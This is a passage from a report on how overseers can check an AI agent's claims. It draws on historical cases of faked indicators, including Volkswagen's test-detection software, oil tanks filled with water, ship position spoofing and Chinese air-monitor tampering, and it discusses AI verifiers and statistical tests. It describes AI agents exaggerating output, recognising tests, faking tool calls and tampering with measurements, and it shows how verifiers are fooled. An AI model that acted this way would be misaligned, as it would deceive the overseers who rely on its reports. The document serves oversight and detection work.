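Counting pumps is expensive, so an overseer may want to calibrate on the agent's past reports instead. The harm this does depends on the kind of errors in those reports. Henderson and colleagues point out that errors in official GDP don't bias the estimated elasticity as long as they are unrelated to the errors in light. Random errors only make the estimate less precise. They also found similar elasticities in countries with good statistics and countries with bad ones. Similarly, reports that are sometimes 100 pumps too high and sometimes 100 too low will still give roughly the right relation if there are enough of them.

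Consistent exaggeration is much worse. Suppose the agent has always added 20%, and so reported 12,000 pumps in months when it built 10,000 and used 750 MWh. The overseer learns that 750 MWh means 12,000 pumps. As long as the agent keeps adding 20%, its reports will perfectly fit the relation the overseer has learned, and if it starts telling the truth, it will seem to be underreporting.

If the overseer calibrates on many similar factories and half of their agents add 20% to their reported output, the learned relation will be about 10% too high. An agent that builds 10,000 pumps and reports 10,000 will then seem to have underreported by 1,000, while one that builds 10,000 and reports 12,000 will seem to have added only 1,000. The overseer can still tell which agents exaggerate, but it will detect only half of the exaggeration.

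Martinez's method has the same weakness, because it measures autocracies against democracies. If democracies overstate their own growth by 10%, autocracies that appear to overstate theirs by 35% are really overstating it by about 49%. An overseer could similarly compare agents that are rewarded for their reports with agents that aren't. But if they are all copies of one model that has learned to exaggerate regardless of reward, the two groups will look the same.

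A few physical counts can repair much of the damage. If the agent's reports are about 20% higher than the counts in five random months, the overseer can divide the learned relation by 1.2. This works only if the agent must file each report before it learns that someone will count.

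## How physical indicators have been faked

Even a carefully calibrated indicator fails once somebody learns to move it without producing the outcome. Documented cases fall into roughly five kinds: dressing up the spot inspectors will visit, recognising the test, filling a container with something cheaper, falsifying the signal an instrument sends, and forging the record. In other cases, the trace is genuine but doesn't mean what it seems to mean.

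### Show fields in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union. Communes competed to announce record harvests, which people called "satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik. A good grain yield at the time was 400 to 500 jin per mu, or about a third of a kilogram per square metre. The highest claims exceeded 130,000 jin per mu, or 97 kilograms per square metre. That much threshed rice would cover the field to a depth of about 17 centimetres, compared with just over half a millimetre for an ordinary crop.

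Visitors could still see such fields. Shortly before they came, local officials had ripe plants pulled up at night from many surrounding fields and crammed into a single plot. An inspector who cut and weighed that plot's crop would have found a great deal of real grain.

The trick moves grain without adding any, so it works only if the faker knows where the visitors will look. Visitors who picked their own field that morning would probably have found an ordinary crop or bare soil. Weighing the whole commune's harvest and dividing it by all of its land would have been an even better check, because moving plants around inside the commune doesn't change the total. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* attributes widespread fraud to the push to meet unrealistic targets, and estimates that thirty million people starved between 1960 and 1962.

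### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators used to approve cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the schedule. According to the regulators' violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.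 Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars around California with portable instruments on board (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. California's regulator also tested the first two cars in its laboratory, where both emitted about half the limit or less.

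The researchers had ruled out some innocent explanations. They checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They also compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's on one car, a Volkswagen Passat, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned the study to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could achieve low emissions, and nobody involved had set out to catch cheating. The award for the work was about $69,000, according to the slides. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

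The gap between road and laboratory emissions didn't prove fraud by itself. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen's employees gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems. The regulators kept asking more specific questions and running their own tests until Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth in September 2015.

The Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it would add tests designed to look for such software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving schedules. The procedure has to be unpredictable as well as the date, because a car that recognises the standard schedule will pass it on any day.

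### Tanks of water with oil on top

Tino De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, an American company that borrowed money against the oil in its storage tanks. A warehousing subsidiary of American Express issued receipts certifying that the oil was there, and banks lent against the receipts. Unlike the auditors of McKesson & Robbins, the subsidiary sent inspectors to look at the stock.

Oil floats on water, so a tank of water with a layer of oil on top looks full of oil from the hatch. De Angelis's people also built hidden compartments into tanks, to reduce the oil needed to fill them, and pumped the same oil from one tank to the next so that inspectors would count it again. American Express had kept the site's staff, who remained close to De Angelis. By 1963 Allied had borrowed $180 million against 900,000 short tons of oil, but it had only 55,000.

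That is about 6% of the claimed amount. Spread evenly across enough ten-metre tanks to hold all the claimed oil, the real oil would have formed a floating layer about 60 centimetres deep. A sample from one metre down would have brought up water, as would 94% of samples from random depths. But if someone had built a narrow compartment of oil directly below the hatch, every sample taken through it would have contained oil. Inspectors therefore need to sample through a second opening as well as at a second depth. They could have avoided counting the same oil twice by measuring all the tanks at once or sealing each one after measuring it.

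An even easier check was to compare Allied's claims with national figures, which showed less soybean and cottonseed oil in the whole country than Allied claimed to have at one site. Nobody with the power to stop the fraud acted on this. De Angelis had bet heavily on oil prices, and when they crashed in November 1963, Allied went bankrupt. The fraud came to light when its creditors went looking for the oil.

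### Ships that broadcast false positions

Large ships have to broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite navigation receiver, and nobody else confirms it before it is broadcast. A tanker crew that wants to hide where it loaded oil can therefore broadcast a false position.

The tanker Skipper broadcast false positions in 2025, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). On 6 July a European radar satellite passed over the ship's broadcast position in the Persian Gulf, and the image showed no ship there, although the Skipper is 333 metres long and should have been easy to see. Two days later, another tracking service located it at an Iranian oil terminal. From late October it broadcast positions off Guyana, but a satellite photographed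 it at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November. The US Coast Guard boarded it in December.

Radar is a good check on a ship's reported position because it doesn't depend on anything the crew transmits. Global Fishing Watch, which monitors shipping, automatically looks for ships over 80 metres long that repeatedly don't appear on radar at their reported positions. Finding a ship at the reported position is weaker evidence than finding none, because a bright spot on a radar image shows that some ship was there but not which one.

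*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ship attracts less suspicion by broadcasting a false position than by switching off its transmitter, because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. The false position is meant to deceive distant observers, since people in the port can see the ship. The paper identifies between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their own positions between November 2024 and February 2025. The low figure counts only ships with sustained runs of impossible movement, such as a tanker travelling at over 60 knots, while the high figure includes ships with a single impossible point.

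Checking ship tracks for impossible movement misses the more convincing fakes. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) describes tankers that broadcast simulations of ordinary voyages, including the approach to the berth. The company, which sells ship-tracking data, estimates that nearly half of the broadcast voyages to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair in the first half of 2025 were probably simulated. It also found more than 50 tankers a month falsifying their positions off Malaysia.

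However, most ships that broadcast wrong positions are probably not faking them. Someone on shore or in an aircraft can transmit counterfeit satellite signals that mislead every receiver in the area, causing ships there to broadcast wrong positions unintentionally. Windward, another tracking company, counted 171,286 vessels affected by jamming of satellite navigation in the second quarter of 2026. On 5 July, outside interference made the Skipper appear to circle an oil terminal for half an hour. The ship probably began broadcasting deliberately falsified positions a few hours later.

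*SeaSpoofFinder*, a 2026 paper on the detection tool of that name, warns in its introduction that AIS data alone can't establish who caused a false position. For Raymaker and colleagues, the best clue is whether nearby ships also showed false positions at the same time. If they did, the cause is probably outside interference. If only one ship did, its operator may be faking the position, but its transmitter may also be broken, or another ship may be using its identity. An overseer who finds one odd sensor reading in a factory should likewise check the neighbouring sensors before accusing the agent.

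### AI-made photographs and receipts

In Austin, Texas, a DoorDash driver accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. The customer posted the picture online next to a photograph of the real door, which looked nothing like the one in the picture, and DoorDash banned the driver (Small's *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*, 2026). Another customer in the city then reported the same experience with a driver who had the same display name, according to ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026).

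Data on fake receipts are better. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of those documents in September, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), and 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. The latest figure is based on 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees, claiming $148,143, or about $100 per receipt.

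These percentages don't show that most receipts are fake, or even that fraud has increased. Some employees may have switched from editing templates to using AI. The figures also leave out fakes the software missed. AppZen's co-founder says in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes are still an extremely small share of all receipts, and that fraudsters keep the amounts low enough for automatic approval.

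A document can lose its value as evidence even when nearly all documents of its kind are genuine. Suppose 5% of drivers' delivery claims are false, and every honest driver sends a photograph. If only one dishonest driver in fifty can produce a convincing fake, a claim with a convincing photograph is false about one time in a thousand. If every dishonest driver can, it is false 5% of the time, the same as without the photograph.

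Asking for more photographs doesn't help much, because the driver can generate those too. The photograph of the door was good evidence because it came from the customer, who wanted the food. For an expense claim, the company can compare the receipt with the card company's record of the payment. It can also ask the restaurant, if it looks up the phone number itself.

### Real traces with the purpose missing

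In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a region of the Soviet Union, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state. The region met this target because farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, and officials bought animals from neighbouring regions. The next year, deliveries collapsed. The meat was real, so weighing it more accurately wouldn't have exposed the scheme, but counting the living animals would have.

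A similar case is a factory that runs its machines empty to use electricity. The meter is correct, so rechecking it is useless, and the overseer has to find out what the machines made, for instance from the steel records. Detailed meter readings may also help, because a press draws power in bursts when stamping panels and more evenly when idling.

Digital activity is even easier to produce without a purpose. An agent that wants to look busy can open files it doesn't need or exchange messages with copies of itself, and the log will record all of this accurately.

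### What faking takes, and how an AI agent changes the cost

| Kind of spoofing | What the faker has to know | What the faker has to control | Cost in the historical case | Cost for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing the spot | Where and when inspectors will look | The surroundings and the workers | A night's labour and damaged crops | Similar for a storeroom, tiny for a folder of files |
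| Recognising the test | How the test differs from ordinary use | Its own behaviour in both | Engineers' time, and worn parts | Almost nothing |
| Filling the container | How inspectors measure | The container and the site staff | Pumping, building work and some real oil | Similar, because somebody has to do the work |
| Falsifying the signal | What a plausible reading looks like | The transmitter | Little, apart from the risk of seizure | Almost nothing if the agent runs the software that relays the readings |
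| Forging the record | What a genuine document looks like | Only the document it submits | Once skill and time, now minutes | Almost nothing, even for thousands |
| Producing a trace without its purpose | Which trace the overseer counts | The machines or the animals | Electricity, or next year's herd | Similar for machines, tiny for digital activity |

An AI agent thus gains most where faking requires only information. To put water in an oil tank, it still has to hire someone, who may refuse or tell the overseer. Volkswagen's deception lasted nearly ten years even though it needed engineers to write the software and managers to approve it. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test needs no accomplices, and there may be no separate software for an investigator to find.

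AI researchers call it measurement tampering when a model alters the measurements of an outcome instead of achieving it. This does happen, but the available rates come from unusual situations and don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work. At least 7% of METR's transcripts contained faked tool calls, but the agents responsible were already trying to game a test. Models invented downloads in 45% of Guo and colleagues' missing-document tasks, where they had almost no honest way to succeed. Both figures concern digital records rather than scales or meters.

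The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite also show that a model can behave differently in a test, but not how often a deployed agent does so. An overseer can look for this in their own agent by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was exposed. Suppose the overseer finds two false reports in 200 announced inspections, and sixteen in 200 later checks of similar work that the agent had no reason to expect. Such a large difference would very rarely occur by chance. The agent may have been recognising the inspections, or it may just work more carefully when told to expect one. In either case, the overseer shouldn't use the announced inspections to estimate how often the agent's other reports are false.

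### Checks that work against several kinds

Unannounced inspections would have prevented the show fields, because moving a crop takes a night, and would have made it harder to pump oil ahead of the inspectors. If an agent can recognise tests, the check also has to resemble ordinary work. For example, ordering a heat pump as a normal customer and then weighing it is a better test than sending an inspector who arrives without warning but asks the standard questions.

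A second measurement should work on a different principle from the first, so that the same trick doesn't defeat both. Radar can contradict a ship's AIS broadcast because the crew can't change the radar image by editing a number, whereas a second AIS receiver would pick up the same false position. If a warehouse reports its stock through sensors, the overseer could compare the readings with the haulier's records of what the lorries weighed as they left.

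Finally, inspectors should sample the inside of a container as well as its top. In a warehouse this means opening boxes from the middle of a pallet, and on a farm it means walking to the fields that visitors can't see from the road. Similarly, a company that examines only expense claims above $200 will miss most fake $100 claims, so it should also pick some small claims at random and check them against the card records.

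## Keeping measurement independent of the party being measured

An agent that can influence whoever measures an indicator doesn't need to fake the indicator itself. China's central government has had this problem with air pollution. It promotes city officials partly on the air quality their cities report, and until the early 2010s those cities took the readings themselves. The government removed their control over the measurements in two steps, first by automating the monitoring stations and then by giving them to outside firms. Researchers have used satellites to check what happened after each step.

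### Automatic stations

Under the old system, city environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central authority, which didn't validate them. An official could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From 2012, cities connected their stations to a network that sends readings to the central government in real time and raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent.

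Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found the exact date of the switch for 654 stations in 123 cities. They then used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the readings before a cut-off date and another to the readings after it, and measures the gap between the two at the cut-off. In simplified form:

reading = usual level of the station + J × (1 after the switch, 0 before) + trend on that side of the switch + season + weather + error

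J is the jump in a station's readings at the switch. If readings drift from 60 up to 64 in the months before the switch and start at 99 the day after, J is 35. Air can get dirtier over a winter, but there is no reason to expect it to get much dirtier on the day a station goes online. Gradual changes therefore don't affect the estimate, although anything else that changed on the same day would.

Reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across) jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average reading after the switch. The old readings had therefore left out roughly a third of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues also used satellite data and weather to estimate what the old readings should have been. They estimated that the true average was 29% above the reported one, so the cities had left out somewhat less than a quarter of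 the pollution.

The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so new equipment can't explain the jump. Satellite measurements of haze didn't jump, and neither did readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities. Some cities might have hidden their earlier underreporting by switching at a time of year when pollution was falling. The 84 cities that switched on the official deadline probably didn't pick the date for that reason, and their jump was 57 micrograms.

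Only 33 of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate showed a statistically clear increase. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger increases. Reported sulphur dioxide, which rarely affected a city's official score, didn't clearly change.

### Cleaner air around the stations

Automating the monitoring stations made it hard for officials to change the numbers, but they could still change the air that the stations sampled. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to compare pollution near the stations with pollution farther away. After automation, pollution near the stations fell by 3.2% relative to places farther away.

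Their summary for policymakers, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), defines "near" as within 3 kilometres and reports no statistically significant change in pollution for cities as a whole. Satellites also detected signs of industrial activity 10.1% less often near the stations, and the air there became more humid, which is consistent with spraying water. The researchers also found 121 official documents, from 72 cities, that set out measures for the areas around monitors, such as restrictions on traffic and coal. Cities that had manipulated their data under the old system showed larger differences between monitored and unmonitored areas.

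People who live near a station do benefit from this, and the station's reading is correct, but it no longer represents the rest of the city.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied 177 mostly smaller cities that received their first automatic monitors in 2015. Local regulators became 60% more likely to take action over air pollution against firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor, compared with firms farther away in the same city. But each additional monitor also reduced pollution across the whole city by about 3%, according to satellite measurements. The earlier finding of no citywide effect may differ because a few monitors mainly shift officials' effort from one area to another, while more monitors leave them fewer places to neglect. The two studies also cover different cities and make different comparisons, which could explain the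 disagreement.

### Outside firms with something to sell

City governments still ran the automatic stations, and some tampered with them. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes removed the material when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose.

In late 2015 the environment ministry therefore hired six private firms to run nearly all the stations from 2016. It grouped the cities into twelve lots and gave each firm two. Each lot was spread over several provinces so that no firm would get too close to local officials. The ministry also paid the operating costs, so no city had power over the fee of the firm monitoring it.

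But the six firms were also major suppliers of monitoring equipment, which cities buy for additional stations of their own. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined 431 contracts between local environmental bureaus and the six firms from 2015 to 2018. They compared each city's purchases from the firm that ran its stations with its purchases from the other five, before and after the reform. Suppose the chance that a city buys from its own monitor in a given quarter rises from 10% to 30%, while the chance that it buys from each of the others rises from 10% to 14%. The 4-point rise presumably reflects a general increase in spending, so the estimated effect of the monitoring relationship is the other 16 points of the 20-point rise.

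The actual estimate was 16.6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 12.5% in 2015. Both numbers cover only city-firm pairs that did business at least once in those years, so they don't apply to every city. Purchases rose mainly in cities whose Communist Party secretary still had a realistic chance of promotion because he or she would be 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress.

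After a city signed a contract with its monitoring firm, reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure, while satellite readings showed no significant change. The decline began only when the contract was signed, which makes it less likely that cities were rewarding firms for favourable readings they had already given. Fisman and colleagues have no direct evidence of a deal, and nobody knows exactly how the reported readings fell. But an innocent explanation would have to explain why the station and satellite readings diverged at that moment.

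Local regulators had been penalising about 3% of the polluting firms in the sample for air pollution each quarter. After a contract, the chance of a penalty rose by 1.8 percentage points for firms 30 to 45 kilometres from a station, although this increase is only weakly significant. The change for firms within 15 kilometres was 2.2 points lower than that, which implies a slight fall. The firms near stations were larger and dirtier on average, so regulators seem to have shifted their attention to firms that mattered less.

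Hiring outside firms may still have been better than leaving the cities in charge of the stations. Axbard and Deng found that station readings followed satellite readings about 40% more closely after the handover. The increase was half as large, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, at "background" stations, whose readings don't count towards officials' evaluations. We would expect this if nobody had been tampering with those stations, though there were too few of them to establish a real difference. Outsourcing could have reduced crude tampering everywhere and still have given some cities a subtler way to get the readings they wanted.

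Fisman and colleagues suggest that the government could have barred cities from buying anything else from the firms that monitored them. The government might then have received fewer bids, because the other business may have helped attract the firms.

### Gujarat's auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed several incentives for pollution auditors at once. The state requires factories that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those fees, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

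The researchers worked with the state regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
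- In the second year, the fund paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at some plants that had stayed under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant below the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

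Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants they were assigned to. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

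Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher fees or repeat measurements each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also give reasons to think the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will still attract customers. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor may make up the numbers.

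In China, the central government chose and paid the monitors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat, but cities could still offer the monitors other business. An overseer who copies the Gujarat system should also bar the parties being measured from making such offers. The overseer should expect independence to cost more, since Gujarat's new audits cost almost twice as much as the old ones.

### A second price index for Argentina

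When the party being measured controls the official measurement and nobody can take that control away, an outsider can build a separate measurement. Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index in early 2007, and the index soon began to show much less inflation than shoppers noticed.

The economist Alberto Cavallo wrote software that recorded the prices on supermarkets' websites every day. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he compared inflation in these prices with official inflation in five Latin American countries from October 2007 to March 2011. The two roughly agreed in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, online prices rose by about 20% a year, while the official index rose by about 8%.

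The four other countries make the comparison convincing. A supermarket's website doesn't list rents or bus fares, so its prices could have risen faster than the general price level, but the same method had worked in those countries, where people trusted the official figures more. The government couldn't alter Cavallo's data by pressuring its statisticians, though it could still influence the prices themselves, and it later imposed controls on many supermarket goods.

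The gap narrowed but did not close when the statistics office introduced a new index in 2014. That index showed inflation of about 24% for the year, while an average of private estimates published by opposition members of Congress showed about 38%. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the index and published a rebuilt one from June 2016. The statistics office now warns users to treat its figures from 2007 to 2015 with caution. The private estimates had provided a usable measure of inflation for years, but the official series improved only after the people in charge of it changed.

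### The path from sensor to overseer

The overseer of an AI agent can look for the same weaknesses by drawing the path a measurement takes and marking every point the agent can reach. Suppose the heat pump factory weighs its loaded lorries on a scale at the gate, and the agent runs the factory's software and purchasing.

| Point on the path | How the agent could reach it | Similar case | Protection |
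|---|---|---|---|
| The load on the scale | Pay someone to load sand | Water sprayed near air monitors | Compare the weights with steel use and customers' receipts |
| The scale | Change its settings, or hire a technician to do it | Gauze in Xi'an's samplers | Seal it and test it with known weights |
| The software that sends the readings | Drop or alter some of them | Readings that passed through city bureaus | Send them directly to the overseer and investigate any that are missing |
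| The stored records | Edit them | Faked tool calls in agents' logs | Store them where the agent can't write |
| The choice of records | Submit last month's, or another factory's | Weighbridge tickets from the busiest weeks only | Have the overseer's own program fetch them |
| The verifier that reads them | Add a persuasive explanation | AI judges misled by confident wording | Use fixed rules wherever possible |
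| The company that maintains the scale | Give it other business | China's monitoring firms | Let the overseer choose and pay it, and ban other contracts |

The agent needs access to only one of these points. A digital signature added at the scale would reveal later changes to a reading, but it would not reveal that the lorry was full of sand instead of the reported cargo.

An agent's purchasing is easy to overlook because the data doesn't pass through it. Even if the agent doesn't intend a bribe, giving more orders to whichever maintenance company causes it the least trouble may lead that company to be lenient. The overseer can check for this by searching the agent's payments for the names of everyone who supplies evidence about it. Nobody has yet run an experiment like Gujarat's on the companies that measure an AI agent's work.

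### AI verifiers and altered evidence

An overseer with too much evidence to read may ask another AI model to assess it. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, using computer networks in which several agents each control part of the equipment. One agent may correctly change the settings on its own router (a device that directs traffic) without having the intended effect elsewhere.

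In EvidenceNet, the agents can't declare their own work finished. Before the work starts, the operator specifies which observations would establish success, which router each must come from and which command must produce it. Afterwards, a program called an evidence broker collects the observations. It labels each one with its source, the command and the time, and adds a fingerprint of the contents that would reveal later editing. If anyone uses the system to change a router's settings, all earlier observations expire. The work counts as finished only if every required observation passes fixed checks and an AI verifier approves.

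The researchers first gave the system 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but were invalid. Some observations came from the wrong router, some had been swapped for others, and some dated from before a fault. A method that looked only at the content accepted all 27 sets, while the checks on source and freshness rejected them all. The AI verifier added nothing to these checks.

A second test used defects that the system's fixed checks didn't cover. The researchers made four altered versions of each of six sound evidence files, 24 in all. One version contained an outdated snapshot, and another attributed an output to a command that nobody had specified. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one. The fourth presented a summary from monitoring software as if it were the router's own output. All four defects were visible in the files.

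Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each read every file three times. Both accepted all 24 altered files every time, along with the six sound ones. A simple rule-based program accepted the six sound files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

The comparison favors the rules because Zhang and colleagues wrote them for these four defects. The program would probably miss a fifth kind. The two verifiers were not the strongest models available, and the 24 files came from only six situations. But the test shows that an overseer can't count agreement between two verifiers as two pieces of evidence. It also suggests using fixed rules for every defect the overseer can define in advance, and a model to look for anything else, without letting the model overrule the rules' findings.

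EvidenceNet also depends on the routers reporting accurately. If someone has taken control of a router, the broker will still collect, label and protect any false reading it sends. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding independent observations for anything important.

### Verifiers that go and look

A verifier can run its own tests instead of only reading what it receives, as the one in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does. One copy of a model lists what a successful result would require, using only the task and a description of the starting state, so the agent's account can't influence the list. Other copies propose tests, run them and review the results. An ordinary program, rather than a model, then determines the verdict. It returns "unverified" if the only support for a result is the record of what the agent did.

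The researchers tested the verifier on programming tasks that an agent had attempted five times each. In 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The verifier picked out a successful attempt in 30 of these, while the same model did so in 24 when it only scored the transcripts.

That advantage may be somewhat overstated. A task counted as correct if any of the attempts tied for first place had succeeded, which helps a method that sorts attempts into a few broad verdicts. With only 36 tasks, luck could also explain part of the difference. Going to look also takes tens of minutes per attempt, while each comparison of transcripts takes seconds.

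The verifier's mistakes show where independence broke down. In one task, the agent had to find the document that was fifth most similar to a query. It ranked the documents wrongly, and the verifier checked the answer against that same ranking, so the two agreed. When the researchers used a stronger model as the verifier, it declined to confirm the result. In another task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier compared the answer with the database the agent had repaired. Both the original and the stronger model accepted the answer. An overseer should therefore check where the reference comes from as well as who makes the comparison. An inspector who counts heat pumps against the agent's own stock list has a similar problem.

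The verifier can also catch errors that an official test misses. One benchmark's tests had passed a fast program for a matrix calculation, but they hardly varied the inputs. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one for which the program gave a wrong answer, and saved that input so that anyone could repeat the check.

### When the verifier is the same model as the agent

Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they may also favour each other's work. Sun and colleagues cite research by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. A company might therefore expect little benefit from having a model check its own results.

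A verifier built on the agent's own model can still help if it runs real tests. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues let an agent use such a verifier while it worked. The agent's successes rose from 63 to 73 on a set of 87 programming tasks, and from 37 to 45 on 50 computer security tasks. But the work took about ten times as long with the verifier, and the researchers didn't compare the results with those of an agent given more time but no verifier. A test that crashes a program provides the same evidence whichever model wrote it, but a model that misses a requirement while doing the work may miss it again when choosing what to test.

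Using a different developer's model should reduce this risk, although two models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. The overseer can measure the overlap by giving both models the same hundred reports, including twenty known to be false, and counting how many false reports both accept. If each model accepts four of the twenty, they would have about one in common if their mistakes were independent. If they have all four in common, the second model caught no false reports that the first missed.

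The overseer should also choose the verifier and keep the agent's operator from changing it. Otherwise a company could try five verifiers and keep the one that approves the most reports, much as the factories in Gujarat shopped for lenient auditors. The overseer should have a person repeat some of the verifier's checks from the original evidence. Gujarat's engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, but the right share for an AI verifier depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

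## Deciding which claims to inspect, and how often

Sending someone to count heat pumps might cost an overseer $200, and an AI agent can file a thousand claims in the time that takes. The overseer therefore has to choose which claims to check. Statistical tests of the reported numbers cost almost nothing and can help the overseer decide where to look first. But they detect only some kinds of false claim, so the overseer should also inspect some claims at random.

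### First digits

In many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Steady growth is one reason for this pattern. A company whose sales grow by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from $1 million to $2 million, but only about 13 months to get from $9 million to $10 million.

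People who make up amounts tend to spread the first digits more evenly than Benford's law predicts, so a ledger in which 11% of payments begin with 9 deserves a closer look. *Significant Digits* (2023) uses the law to look for fraudulent cryptocurrency addresses, and notes that some sophisticated criminals matched it in the first digits but not the second.

The Benford's law test is invalid for numbers that vary within a narrow range. If heat pumps sell for about $2,000, nearly all honest invoices will begin with 1 or 2. Telephone numbers don't follow the law either, and rounding can distort the first digits. The test also needs a lot of data. *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*, a 2026 study of Albanian health insurance, warns that at a health centre with fewer than thirty prescribers, the first digits mostly reflect the small sample.

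Passing a Benford's law test is weak evidence of honesty, because anyone who knows the law can generate numbers that fit it. *Double-Crossing Benford's Law* (2021) generated fake accounting entries that passed all three popular versions of the test that it tried.

### Bunching below a threshold

If a reward depends on staying below a limit, an overseer can check whether suspiciously many results fall just below it. When Chinese cities still reported their own air pollution, officials' evaluations included the number of "blue-sky days", when the pollution index was 100 or lower. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the cut-off and none just over it, according to the consultant Steven Andrews (Time, *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*).

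Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for such breaks in ten years of daily readings. They compared how common readings were just below and just above the cut-off, and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. For PM10, which caused most of the bad days, the test flagged 61 of 111 cities. Its false alarm rate was 5%, so it would have flagged about six if every city had reported honestly. Ghanem and Zhang found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from having a blue-sky day.

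An overseer can do a simpler version by hand. Suppose an AI agent earns a bonus for each order that arrives within 48 hours, and it reports 20 orders that arrived within half an hour of that limit, before or after. Delivery times depend on traffic and weather, so we would expect about ten on each side. If each order is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that 15 or more fall just under the limit is

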